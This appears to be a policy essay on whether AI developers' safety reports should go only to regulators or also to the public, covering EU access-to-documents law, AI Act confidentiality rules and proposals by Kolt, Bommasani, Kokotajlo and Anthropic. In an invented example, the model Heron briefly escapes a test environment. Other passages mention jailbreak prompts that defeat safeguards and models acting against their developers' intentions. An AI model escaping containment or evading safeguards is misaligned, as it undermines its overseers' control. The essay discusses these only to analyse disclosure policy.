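Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that EU institutions hold, including those they receive from companies. An applicant doesn't have to give a reason, and the Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. If a journalist asked for Heron's Model Report, the Commission would normally consult Alder and then consider the exceptions in Article 4 of the Regulation. Three are especially relevant:

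- **Commercial interests.** Alder's training methods and its plans for new models would probably qualify. A general statement that Heron gives novices some help with biology would be harder to withhold.
- **Inspections, investigations and audits.** This exception is strongest while the AI Office is investigating Heron. It is weaker for a routine report when no case is open.
- **Public security.** This could cover prompts that defeat Heron's safeguards, or details of how Alder protects the weights.

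Even when a document falls under the exception for commercial interests or investigations, the Commission must release it if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This does not apply to the exception for public security.

EU courts expect an applicant to give specific reasons for an override, not just a general appeal to transparency. The journalist might argue that people need to know about a danger in order to protect themselves. The Commission could reply that the AI Office has the report and can act on it. The journalist would have a better chance with evidence of a particular danger that the AI Office had not dealt with, but such evidence is hard to find without seeing the report.

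To withhold documents, the Commission must usually examine each one and explain how its release would cause harm. But in state aid, merger and cartel cases, the Court of Justice lets it presume that documents in the case file are confidential, partly because special rules already limit who may see them. The Commission could make the same argument about its files in AI Act investigations, but the argument is weaker for reports that companies submit routinely. The Court has refused to apply such a presumption to clinical study reports on medicines.

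If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. The journalist might therefore get a heavily redacted Model Report, which could still reveal more than a company's own summary. After a refusal, the journalist can ask the Commission to reconsider. The journalist can then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, though the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to release anything.

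Journalists have used such requests to obtain papers about how the Act was made. In June 2023, *Time* magazine published a paper in which OpenAI had argued to EU officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. The Commission had released it after a freedom-of-information request. The paper was about the wording of a draft law, so releasing it raised fewer difficulties than releasing test results or security details would.

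### Confidentiality during an investigation

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect in August 2026, sets separate rules for when the Commission evaluates a model or considers a fine. Independent experts who test a model for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging of what the testers do, so even the developer may not know exactly how they tested its model.

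Only the company under investigation has a right to see the Commission's file, and only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. A few of the company's outside lawyers and experts can normally see unredacted documents but may not show them to the company. A business that builds on the model and has made a formal complaint can comment before the Commission closes the case. The Regulation gives campaigners, researchers and ordinary users no similar right.

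The Commission must not disclose business secrets from these proceedings, but it can require a company that claims secrecy to justify the claim for each document, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company fails to respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can disclose information over the company's objection if the information isn't secret or if there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure". It must give the company at least a week to object, then wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

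The Commission can therefore publish quite a lot, but no article of the Regulation requires it to publish a decision to open or close a case, keep a model off the market temporarily or impose a fine. One article lets it ask a company to identify the confidential parts of a decision, which suggests the Commission expects to share or publish edited decisions.

### Secrecy claims that an authority reviews

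In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) argue that companies should not have the final say on what counts as secret. Under their proposal, a company that wants to withhold information would have to justify this to an authority. The authority would decide, record its reasons and require as much disclosure as possible, and a court could review the decision.

Margoni and King rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case on EU data protection law. The Court of Justice ruled that a company could not refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret, and that an authority or court had to weigh the interests in each case. They believe the same reasoning should apply to the AI Act where fundamental rights are at stake. This reasoning fits a copyright holder who wants to know whether a company used her work. It is harder to extend to a member of the public who wants to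 read a Model Report, because the person in the data protection case had a specific legal right to information about herself.

Margoni and King apply their argument mainly to the training-data summary. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. They doubt that large collections of public web pages often meet this test, although a company's method of selecting the pages might. They conclude that the Commission's form leaves too much to the company's discretion and could produce summaries that nobody can verify.

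This criticism applies even more strongly to Measure 10.2, which lets a company remove "sensitive commercial information" without showing that it meets the legal test for a trade secret. In principle, a company could remove an embarrassing test result by arguing that it would hurt sales. The rules for investigations already include much of what Margoni and King want, such as justifications for each document and a reasoned decision when the Commission rejects an objection. But those rules apply only once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.

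### What the same lawmakers required of online platforms

The European Parliament and the Council passed the Digital Services Act in 2022, two years before the AI Act. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and pay for an independent audit.

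Article 42 of that law requires them to publish the results of the risk assessment, the measures they took in response, the audit report and an account of how they acted on the auditor's recommendations. A company can remove confidential information and details that would endanger security, but it must then send regulators the full version with its reasons for the removals. The Commission must publish its main decisions under the law, including fines, with confidential information removed.

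| | Digital Services Act, Article 42 | Code of Practice, Measure 10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Legal duty | Promise by companies that sign |
| When publication is required | Every year | Only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| What the company publishes | Results of the risk assessment, measures taken and audit reports | Summaries of the framework and Model Report |
| Reasons for removals | Must go to the regulators | Not required |
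| Deadline | Three months after the company receives the audit report | None |

Under the Digital Services Act, the public can wait more than a year to see a platform's risk assessment. The first group of platforms had to assess their risks by August 2023, but most of those assessments did not become public until November 2024. An AI company might replace its model in that time.

A report on how a model's biology safeguards fail could be more useful to a criminal than a report on how a platform recommends videos. This is a reason to let AI companies redact more, but it does not explain why they may decide whether to publish at all, since the Digital Services Act already lets platforms redact sensitive details.

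The two laws can apply to the same company. Margoni and King report that ChatGPT's search function averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the EU between October 2024 and March 2025, just under the threshold at that time. If the Commission designates a chatbot's search service as very large, the developer must publish a risk assessment of that service. The developer could still decide under Measure 10.2 that a summary of the Model Report for the underlying model is unnecessary.

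### Who receives each document

The entries for the safety framework, the Model Report and the detailed file apply only to companies that have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

| Document | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary | Everyone | The whole document |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it; companies building on the model get part of it | Nothing required, though the Code encourages companies to consider publishing it |
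| Notice that a model has passed the systemic-risk threshold | The Commission | The model's place on a public list, if the Commission classifies it as having systemic risk |
| Safety framework | The AI Office, unredacted | A summary if necessary, unless all the company's models are exempt |
| Model Report | The AI Office, with removals only where national security law requires them | A summary if necessary, unless the model is exempt |
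| Detailed file on design, tests and safeguards | The AI Office, on request | Nothing required |
| Serious incident report | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Nothing required, though authorities may issue warnings |
| Commission's investigation file | The company under investigation, with limits | Nothing required |
| Registration of a high-risk system | The EU database, or a national register for critical infrastructure | Most entries in the EU database, but not those for policing, migration, asylum and border control |

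## The case for reporting to government only

People who favour confidential reporting agree that someone outside an AI company should see its safety information. They expect that a government office can act on it without the harm that publication might cause. Few of them want the public to learn nothing, and their arguments differ in how much secrecy they justify.

### A proposal and a law

The main academic statement of this view is a 2024 proposal by Kolt and colleagues, under which developers would report to governments, each other and selected experts, but not to the public. Three of the ten authors, including Kolt, worked on it at Google DeepMind, which would be one of the companies reporting. The proposal seems to assume that companies will keep publishing some documents, since it lists copies of public technical reports among what governments should receive.

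Kolt and colleagues expect developers to worry about losing trade secrets, damaging their reputations, being sued, and taking part when their competitors don't. To address these concerns, they propose removing the company's name from some reports before other developers and outside experts see them, though governments would still get the name. Companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they report in good faith. A law making reporting compulsory could protect companies from liability arising from their reports and penalise those that misreport deliberately or negligently.

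The United States briefly had a government-only duty of this kind. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest models. According to Kolt and colleagues, companies had to report their test results, their training and development work, and who owned and held the model weights. For models trained mainly on genetic sequences, the reporting threshold was 10^23 training operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The order did not specify the reports' exact contents or format.

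The order did not require companies to publish their reports, so when President Trump revoked it in January 2025, outsiders had no public series of reports to compare later models against.

Some companies have made similar voluntary promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Google DeepMind, which "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with. This may include test results and plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality. The promise scored 50% because words like "aim" and "may" leave the company free not to share anything.

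### Details that could help an attacker

The security argument for reporting only to government is that a company can't choose who reads a public report, or take it back later. If the report contains a prompt that defeats a model's biology safeguards, a terrorist can copy it as easily as a researcher can. A government office could give the prompt only to the people who need it. The argument holds only if the details would help an attacker and the office can keep them secure. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals might intercept confidential reports, or that the intended recipients might misuse them.

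The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, applies the argument to biology tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* distinguishes two dangers. An information hazard is content that someone could use to cause harm. An attention hazard arises when a report alerts people to a way of misusing AI that they might not have considered. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that neither will result. It proposes three levels:

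- **The public** would normally see the research question, the general method, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- **Trusted networks**, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, would also see detailed accounts of how an attack might work and how testers strengthened the model's abilities.
- **The developer and, when appropriate, government agencies** would keep specific vulnerabilities and training data to themselves, sharing them only with others who need them for a decision.

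The second level is disputed. Testers often give a model extra tools or training to find out what a skilled user could make it do, and describing how they did this could help an attacker do the same. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also treats methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities as potentially too sensitive to share. But without some description, readers can't tell whether a low score means the model is safe or the testers didn't try very hard. The Forum reports that many experts wanted these methods made public. It suggests that companies could at least publish how many hours the testers spent.

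One objection to secrecy is that attackers can find many weaknesses on their own, so it mainly keeps information from defenders. Most participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues easily got past the models' safeguards, and hiding one successful prompt achieves little if many others work.

Supporters can reply that secrecy gives the developer time to fix a vulnerability before more people exploit it. The Forum would allow wider sharing once the developer has fixed the vulnerability, or after a set period such as 12 months. Without that limit, a company could keep a vulnerability secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

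The security argument mostly supports withholding details rather than general findings, since an attacker learns little from a statement that a model gives novices some help. The Forum makes an exception for models that cross a danger threshold, for which researchers might publish little more than an overall risk level. The public would then learn the least about the most dangerous models, even though it has the most reason to question a company's decision to release them. Some experts want more openness than usual when a company claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders can then check the claim and there should be less dangerous material to hide.

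### Trade secrets and fuller reports

A useful safety report often includes information that competitors would want, such as how a company trained its model or which tasks it has automated. If the report will be public, the company has good reason to remove these details or describe them vaguely, so a regulator that relied on the public version would know less than one that received a confidential report. The EU Code follows this reasoning by letting companies remove commercial information from a public summary but not from the Model Report they send to the AI Office.

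Companies share more in private than they publish. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already give many details of their tests to outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes. Fear of exposing secrets can also reduce reporting in other fields. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of incident reporting for AI agents, gives the example of the gap in the Biological Weapons Convention's system for verifying compliance.

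But developers have also shared sensitive information for a report they knew would be public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR non-public information about their internal use of AI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and they had no right to approve the final publication. This suggests that a public report does not necessarily stop companies from cooperating, at least if they trust the people writing it.

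However, the companies took part voluntarily and still had some protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the public report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. When METR and the research organisation Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI later in 2026, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

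Both cases support writing a full report for people who need the details and an edited version for everyone else. Trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding the edited version, because a competitor gains little from reading that a safeguard failed if the report doesn't explain how the safeguard works.

### Whether companies will look for faults

The candour argument is that companies may avoid investigating their own models if they must publish whatever they find. Companies decide how hard to look, and the findings could produce damaging headlines. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. In their paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues similarly warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their internal governance closely.

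*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models this reasoning mathematically. A firm can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Customers grow suspicious of a silent firm, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never investigated. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm must also publish bad news, so investigating is worth less to it and fewer firms do so. Customers then get a larger share of a smaller amount of information. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society.

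The model compares publication with silence, whereas a company under government-only reporting must still tell the regulator. It therefore supports the claim that publicity can discourage investigation, but does not show that confidential reporting solves the problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose Alder's model Heron briefly gets out of a test environment without doing harm. Alder can investigate this near miss thoroughly for €2 million, with a 25% chance of finding a serious fault. Fixing the fault would save Alder €12 million in later losses. If Alder had to publish the fault, the bad publicity would cost it €6 million.

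A full investigation is worth €1 million to Alder on average if the report is confidential (0.25 × 12 − 2). If the report is published, Alder loses €0.5 million on average (0.25 × (12 − 6) − 2), so it does not investigate. Alder breaks even on average when publicity costs it €4 million.

Other people could lose much more than Alder. If the fault would cause them €40 million of harm on average, the investigation is worth €11 million to Alder and everyone else combined (0.25 × (12 + 40) − 2). Alder would still not investigate, because of the €6 million publicity cost.

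Lawmakers could instead require companies to investigate every near miss. Suppose the fine for not investigating is €10 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, so ignoring the near miss costs €1 million on average. Alder will now investigate, but it might choose a quick check that costs €0.5 million and has only a 5% chance of finding the fault. The table shows Alder's average gain or loss from each choice, in millions of euros.

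| Rule | No investigation | Quick check | Full investigation | What Alder does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report | 0 | +0.1 | +1.0 | Full investigation |
| Published report | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | Nothing |
| Published report, with a duty to investigate | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | Quick check |
| Published report, with a duty to investigate fully | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 | Full investigation |

In the last row, Alder faces the same average fine for a quick check as for doing nothing. A duty to investigate can therefore remove the harm that publicity does, but only if the regulator can recognise a poor investigation.

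Polinsky and Shavell agree that compulsory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly control how firms gather information, but they say regulators know too little to do so. When they wrote, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke was toxic. The problem is harder for AI regulators, because a new model may fail in ways that nobody anticipated when writing the rules.

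Punishing concealment more severely doesn't solve the problem either. According to *The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018), stricter enforcement makes firms less likely to report selectively, but it also makes them search for less information. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) considers firms that can investigate their suppliers' social and environmental effects. It finds that when a firm doesn't already know those effects, the market learns most if the firm can investigate unobserved and choose whether to disclose the evidence. All these results come from mathematical models, none of which was built to describe AI companies.

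The best objection to the candour argument is that ignoring a fault can lead to worse publicity later. Suppose there is a one in three chance that Heron's fault will cause a public incident if Alder ignores it, and that the headlines would then cost Alder €18 million. Fixing the fault now saves another €6 million on average, so a full investigation is worth €1 million even if Alder must publish what it finds (0.25 × (12 + 6 − 6) − 2). The risk of publicity about actual harm can therefore encourage companies to investigate, even though having to publish their findings can discourage them. Supporters of confidentiality can reply that many faults never cause a visible incident, or cause one that nobody traces back to the model.

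Confidential reporting also has limits. The table assumes that reporting to the regulator costs Alder nothing. If the regulator responded with a fine or an order that cost Alder more than €4 million, Alder would have no more reason to investigate than if the report were public. Charnock, Williams and colleagues add that courts may be able to demand incident reports and board minutes once a company has shared them with outside evaluators. This is why Kolt and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that report. But if the protection is too broad, a company might escape responsibility for a fault by reporting it. Companies may also investigate too little when they are free not to disclose what they find, according to *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, another theoretical study.

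The need for candour can justify withholding a whole report, because even a heavily redacted one might produce the headline that Alder fears. Publishing reports without company names would be less drastic, and EU aviation rules already require identifying details to be removed. But Kolt and colleagues note that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran, and with so few frontier developers, they could often guess. The candour argument is much weaker for tests that the law requires and specifies in detail, since a company can't choose to skip them.

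### Who can interpret the results

A test score can mean very little without the details behind it. Mythos 5.1's virology scores, for example, were above the level that Anthropic considers notable. A reader might conclude that a model just below that level is safe, or that one just above it lets anyone make a weapon. A regulator can ask how the company chose the level and how much scores vary between runs, then compare the answers with other developers' answers.

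Schuett and colleagues make a related argument about regulating frontier AI. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but think regulators are better able to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules in advance. To judge this, a regulator needs detailed reports and the chance to question the people who wrote them. They also say that governments urgently need to build regulators' capacity, so this argument for confidential reporting partly depends on skills that regulators may not have yet.

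One group of testers has withheld some results because they could be misread. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past their safeguards. It gives each system an overall grade, but reports on each kind of harm only for all the systems combined. Child-safety experts advised that separate results for each system would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. The benchmark's developers agreed in principle, but decided that results this sensitive should come with margins of error. They could not yet provide these, and plan to publish the separate results once they can.

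Their decision suggests that the danger of misreading justifies delaying publication or explaining results better, but not permanent secrecy. Critics of confidentiality can also point out that regulators make mistakes, which outside experts can correct only if they see the evidence. McCaslin and colleagues argue that detailed public reporting allows peer review and helps developers learn from each other's tests.

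Supporters can reply that a regulator can demand the missing data, while an outsider has only what the company published. That is a good reason to give the regulator more information than the public, but not to give the public none, because the regulator can still ask questions after a summary is published.

### News that speeds up competitors

When one developer reveals a major advance, its competitors learn that the advance is possible and may learn roughly how to achieve it. To catch up, they may put more money into the same research or spend less time on safety tests. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a company that moves a large share of its computing power from serving customers to internal AI research. If it had to disclose this publicly, other companies might feel forced to speed up their own research.

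Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing such figures only as broad summaries. If a figure can't be summarised safely, the company would give it to regulators, or to outside evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements. Some facts, such as which model family an internal system belongs to, could become public after a short delay.

One objection is that developers already advertise their advances to attract customers and investors. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed test results and described a large jump in the model's hacking ability. Secrecy also gives other people less time to prepare. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that companies should tell the public about new capabilities closer to when they notice them. A hospital or a power company could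 use the extra weeks to strengthen its defences.

Supporters can reply that a company chooses what to advertise and when. A legal duty to publish could force it to reveal an advance months earlier, along with research plans it would never announce. This is a fair point about plans and unreleased models, but it is unclear how much publication would speed up competitors. Charnock and colleagues consider the risk minimal for the disclosures they propose. Secrecy could also make a race worse if companies overestimate how far ahead their competitors are.

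Redaction doesn't solve this problem, because competitors may react just to learning that an advance is possible. The rivalry argument can therefore justify keeping the whole finding confidential for a time, even if it contains nothing useful to an attacker. The argument is much weaker once the company releases the model, because competitors can then test its abilities themselves.

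## The case for telling the public as well

People who want companies to publish safety information mostly accept that a regulator should get more detail than the public. They object when the public gets nothing, or only what a company chooses to release. Their proposals for how much to publish range from a summary of test results to nearly all AI research.

### What the main proposals would publish

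The California report by Bommasani and colleagues argues that AI companies disclose so little that they could publish much more with almost no harm to security or trade secrets. For example, a company loses little by publishing something its competitors already know. The report doesn't endorse any particular law.

In Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed ways to make frontier AI development more transparent. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Newsom had just vetoed, but both thought the public knew too little to debate AI policy sensibly. Kokotajlo went further in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, where AGI means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every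 cognitive task.

Anthropic made its own proposal in July 2025. The *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is a two-page outline for a law, and the post *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) explains it.

Three of the four proposals mention a safety case, which is a company's argument for why its model won't cause a catastrophe.

| Proposal | What companies would publish | What they could keep back |
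|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | How they obtain training data, manage risks (including their safety cases), protect model weights and test models before release, and how people use the models | Specific vulnerabilities until those who can fix them have had notice; trade secrets, which could go to government; incident reports, which could also be confidential |
| Ball and Kokotajlo | The fact that a model has reached a major new capability, as soon as the company notices; the goals and principles it trains models to follow; its safety case | How it achieved the capability; possibly its own name; sensitive parts of the safety case |
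| Kokotajlo | The best scores of its internal models, once they pass an agreed level; an up-to-date safety case that the public can comment on | Model weights |
| Anthropic | Its safety framework; a system card for each new model or major new capability; a statement that it has followed the framework | Trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially endanger the public or the model's security |

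Besides the publication of documents, Ball and Kokotajlo want legal protection for whistleblowers. In his essay, Kokotajlo also proposes giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company still uses internally, and letting employees criticise the safety case in public without getting approval first.

Timing is the biggest difference. Anthropic's system card is due when a model is released, whereas Ball and Kokotajlo want an announcement when the company first sees the new capability. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies usually saw a new capability three to nine months before the public heard about it.

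Anthropic's proposal also covers a limited set of dangers. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that cause serious harm by acting against the intentions of their developers and users. It seems to exclude cases where a criminal deliberately uses a model to attack, say, a power company. The proposal would exempt smaller developers, and the company suggested possible cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

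"Confidential business information" is a broad exemption, much like the "sensitive commercial information" that the EU Code lets companies remove from public summaries. But under Anthropic's proposal the public version would have to identify each omission and briefly justify it, which the Code doesn't require.

### More people checking the work

A small team of officials can miss a mistake in a safety report. Bommasani and colleagues think outsiders are well placed to find such mistakes because thousands are willing to look, they have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff, and they have no commercial ties to the developer.

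A larger readership could be more likely to catch a mistake, even if each reader is less likely to notice it. To use invented numbers, suppose the Model Report for Alder's model Heron describes a badly designed test. If ten officials read it and each has a 10% chance of spotting the problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9^10). If 300 outsiders read a public version and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one spots it is 95% (1 − 0.99^300). Both figures assume that readers don't all have the same blind spots. The second also assumes that the public version describes the test, so this argument supports publishing methods and reasoning as well as conclusions.

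METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, for which four companies supplied non-public information, provides some evidence for wider disclosure. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR evaluator who ran the project says that each question needed an obvious link to the risk under study, so METR couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a very small group at METR could discuss the answers. After the companies finished their redactions, more people could join the discussion, and these people raised many new considerations. The evaluator doesn't list them, so it is hard to tell how much they would have changed the report.

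Those people were fellow specialists, though, and a regulator could bring in more specialists without publishing anything. Kolt and colleagues' scheme already includes selected experts. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a 2026 proposal from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, accepts that adding specialists would help, especially if rival companies could examine each other's work. But it points out that the government would have to choose the right experts, and that AI companies share an interest in avoiding industry-wide regulation.

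Outsiders can also test many released models without reading any report, but not models that only the company's staff use. Bommasani and colleagues say that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and campaigners signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this research.

### When a regulator can't or won't act

Confidential reporting depends on the office that receives the reports. The office may have too few staff, rely too heavily on the companies for expertise, or face political pressure to leave them alone. If the reports are secret, people outside the office may never find out about these problems.

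Recent events in the United States make this worry more concrete. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) assesses the safety of new AI models for the government. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. But in October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

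The government has also said little about how it tests the most capable models. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued, as Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government then released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus describes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). He says the framework has been revealed only "very partly".

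These reports suggest that outsiders would have trouble finding out if someone had suppressed a warning about a dangerous model, though none of them shows that this has happened. If companies published their test results, people could compare what the regulator knew with what it did.

A published report can give parliaments, courts and official auditors a reason to examine a weak regulator. These bodies can often see confidential documents and ask why an agency did nothing, so some would say the answer is better supervision, not public files. But they have many agencies to watch and need some reason to look at this one.

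Public disclosure can also help a good regulator. The AI 2040 plan describes a hypothetical case in which a company complains that biased officials are punishing it, although the officials are responding reasonably to evidence of danger. If the evidence is secret, neither the public nor the company's customers can tell who is right.

### Other people with decisions to make

People outside the EU use the same models, but a health ministry in Kenya can't read Heron's Model Report before deciding whether to use Heron in its clinics. The report is also unavailable to an insurer pricing a payroll company's cover against AI-assisted break-ins, or to a pension fund deciding whether to invest in Alder.

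Employees may know a lot about their own project but not what their company has told the authorities about it. If the company publishes its safety case, an engineer can notice if it doesn't match what happened.

Bommasani and colleagues also expect publication to make companies compete on safety, which they call a "race to the top". If safety practices are public and independently checked, a company that does less than its rivals will stand out and may attract more scrutiny. This effect depends on customers or investors caring enough about the difference to act on it, and they may care more about price and performance.

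Some of these people can get information privately. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's real AI leverage* argues that the documents companies prepare under the AI Act make it easier to pass test results to regulators and to companies building on a model. A large insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that won't answer its questions.

These channels leave gaps. The Act gives companies that build on a model a right to some technical information, but gives insurers, investors and ordinary customers no similar right. Foreign governments would need agreements with the EU or with each developer to get this information. A public report reaches all of these groups at once, as well as people the company would never have thought to contact.

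### A claim to know about the danger

Some supporters think people are entitled to know about serious risks to them, whether or not the information leads to better decisions. Ball and Kokotajlo apply this to the goals and principles that companies train their models to follow. They write that as AI becomes part of the economy and government, people deserve to know these "as a matter of basic democratic rights".

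Warnings about many products are useful because buyers can avoid the danger. But Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that people can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have deployed it widely. Someone who never uses a chatbot could still die in an epidemic that someone else started with a chatbot's help. One could conclude that telling this person about the risk would only worry them.

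People who can't avoid a risk on their own can still vote, protest or support a new law. Ball and Kokotajlo point out that the leading companies have all said AI policy should be set democratically, but that is hard if voters and even many experts don't know what the companies are building. A misinformed public might demand bad laws or fail to demand necessary ones.

Elected governments keep military and intelligence secrets on their citizens' behalf, so a democratic right to know can't cover everything. A voter needs to know that Heron can help novices with dangerous biology and why Alder released it anyway, but not how to defeat its safeguards. The argument from a right to know supports publishing less technical detail than the argument about finding mistakes, but it holds even if only a few people read the report.

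### Promises that others can enforce

When a company publishes a safety framework, anyone can compare its promises with its conduct. A law can also penalise the company for breaking those promises. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability.

Under Anthropic's proposal, it would be illegal for a company to make intentionally false or materially misleading statements about whether it was following its framework. An employee who exposed such a statement would be reporting a breach of the law, so existing whistleblower protections could apply. A state's attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, although companies would get 30 days to correct them. Anthropic also says a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models become more powerful.

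Public claims can have legal consequences even without a special AI law. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it deceived consumers about how safe ChatGPT was, particularly for children. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

The AI Office can hold a company to its framework even if the framework is confidential, but then only the Office can notice a breach. Publishing the framework lets journalists, customers and former employees notice too, though detection still depends a lot on chance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers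 and the attorney general's suspicions.

A company can also protect itself by promising less. If Alder can be penalised for breaking a promise to test every new version of Heron, its lawyers may prefer to say that it tests new versions "where appropriate". Anthropic's proposal deals with this only partly. The framework would have to explain how the company assesses and reduces each catastrophic risk, name a responsible senior officer and describe how staff can raise concerns, but the company would decide how demanding its tests and safeguards were.

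### Secret development of very powerful AI

Kokotajlo's essay is mainly about what happens inside the first company to build AGI. He expects its leaders to keep the system secret for months while using it to automate their research and build even more powerful systems. They would worry about a public backlash, competitors trying harder to catch up, and someone shutting them down.

A few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this to the secret Manhattan Project. Some of its physicists feared that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues calculated that it wouldn't. He expects equally serious disputes about AGI, with "fewer calculations and more speculation".

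Kokotajlo sees two ways this could end badly. The group might decide that a dangerous system is safe. Or the system might do exactly what the group wanted, which would give a handful of people enormous power over everyone else. Government-only reporting doesn't solve either problem if the officials who receive the reports belong to the group. Kokotajlo expects companies to tell the White House because its support would protect them.

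Kokotajlo admits that publication wouldn't take the decisions away from these people, but he thinks it would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety case and make it harder to seize power unnoticed.

Kokotajlo used to share the usual worry that publicity would make competitors speed up. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out through spying. He notes that the Manhattan Project was hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument is more convincing about China than about other American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb programme. He says he isn't confident about any of this, and is even less sure of his particular policies.

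The AI 2040 plan goes much further, in an imagined agreement between the United States and China to limit the pace of AI development. Under "total research transparency", nearly all code, experiments and algorithms would be public, and anyone could buy computing time to experiment on the newest models. Model weights and some training data would stay locked inside the data centres. The plan estimates very roughly that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects, compared with 47% if governments released only edited reports. It accepts the extra leakage on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects.

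The plan acknowledges that companies might avoid research that could make them look bad if they couldn't hide the results, which is the candour problem again. The METR evaluator likes the idea but thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is more likely, because the plan would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

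Kokotajlo's earlier suggestions are much easier to adopt. A company could publish its best internal test scores and a safety case without revealing how it trained the model. But lawmakers have been reluctant to make companies disclose much about internal models. According to a California Assembly analysis, they removed risk assessments of such models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and instead had companies send confidential summaries to a state office.

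### Whether disclosure replaces real rules

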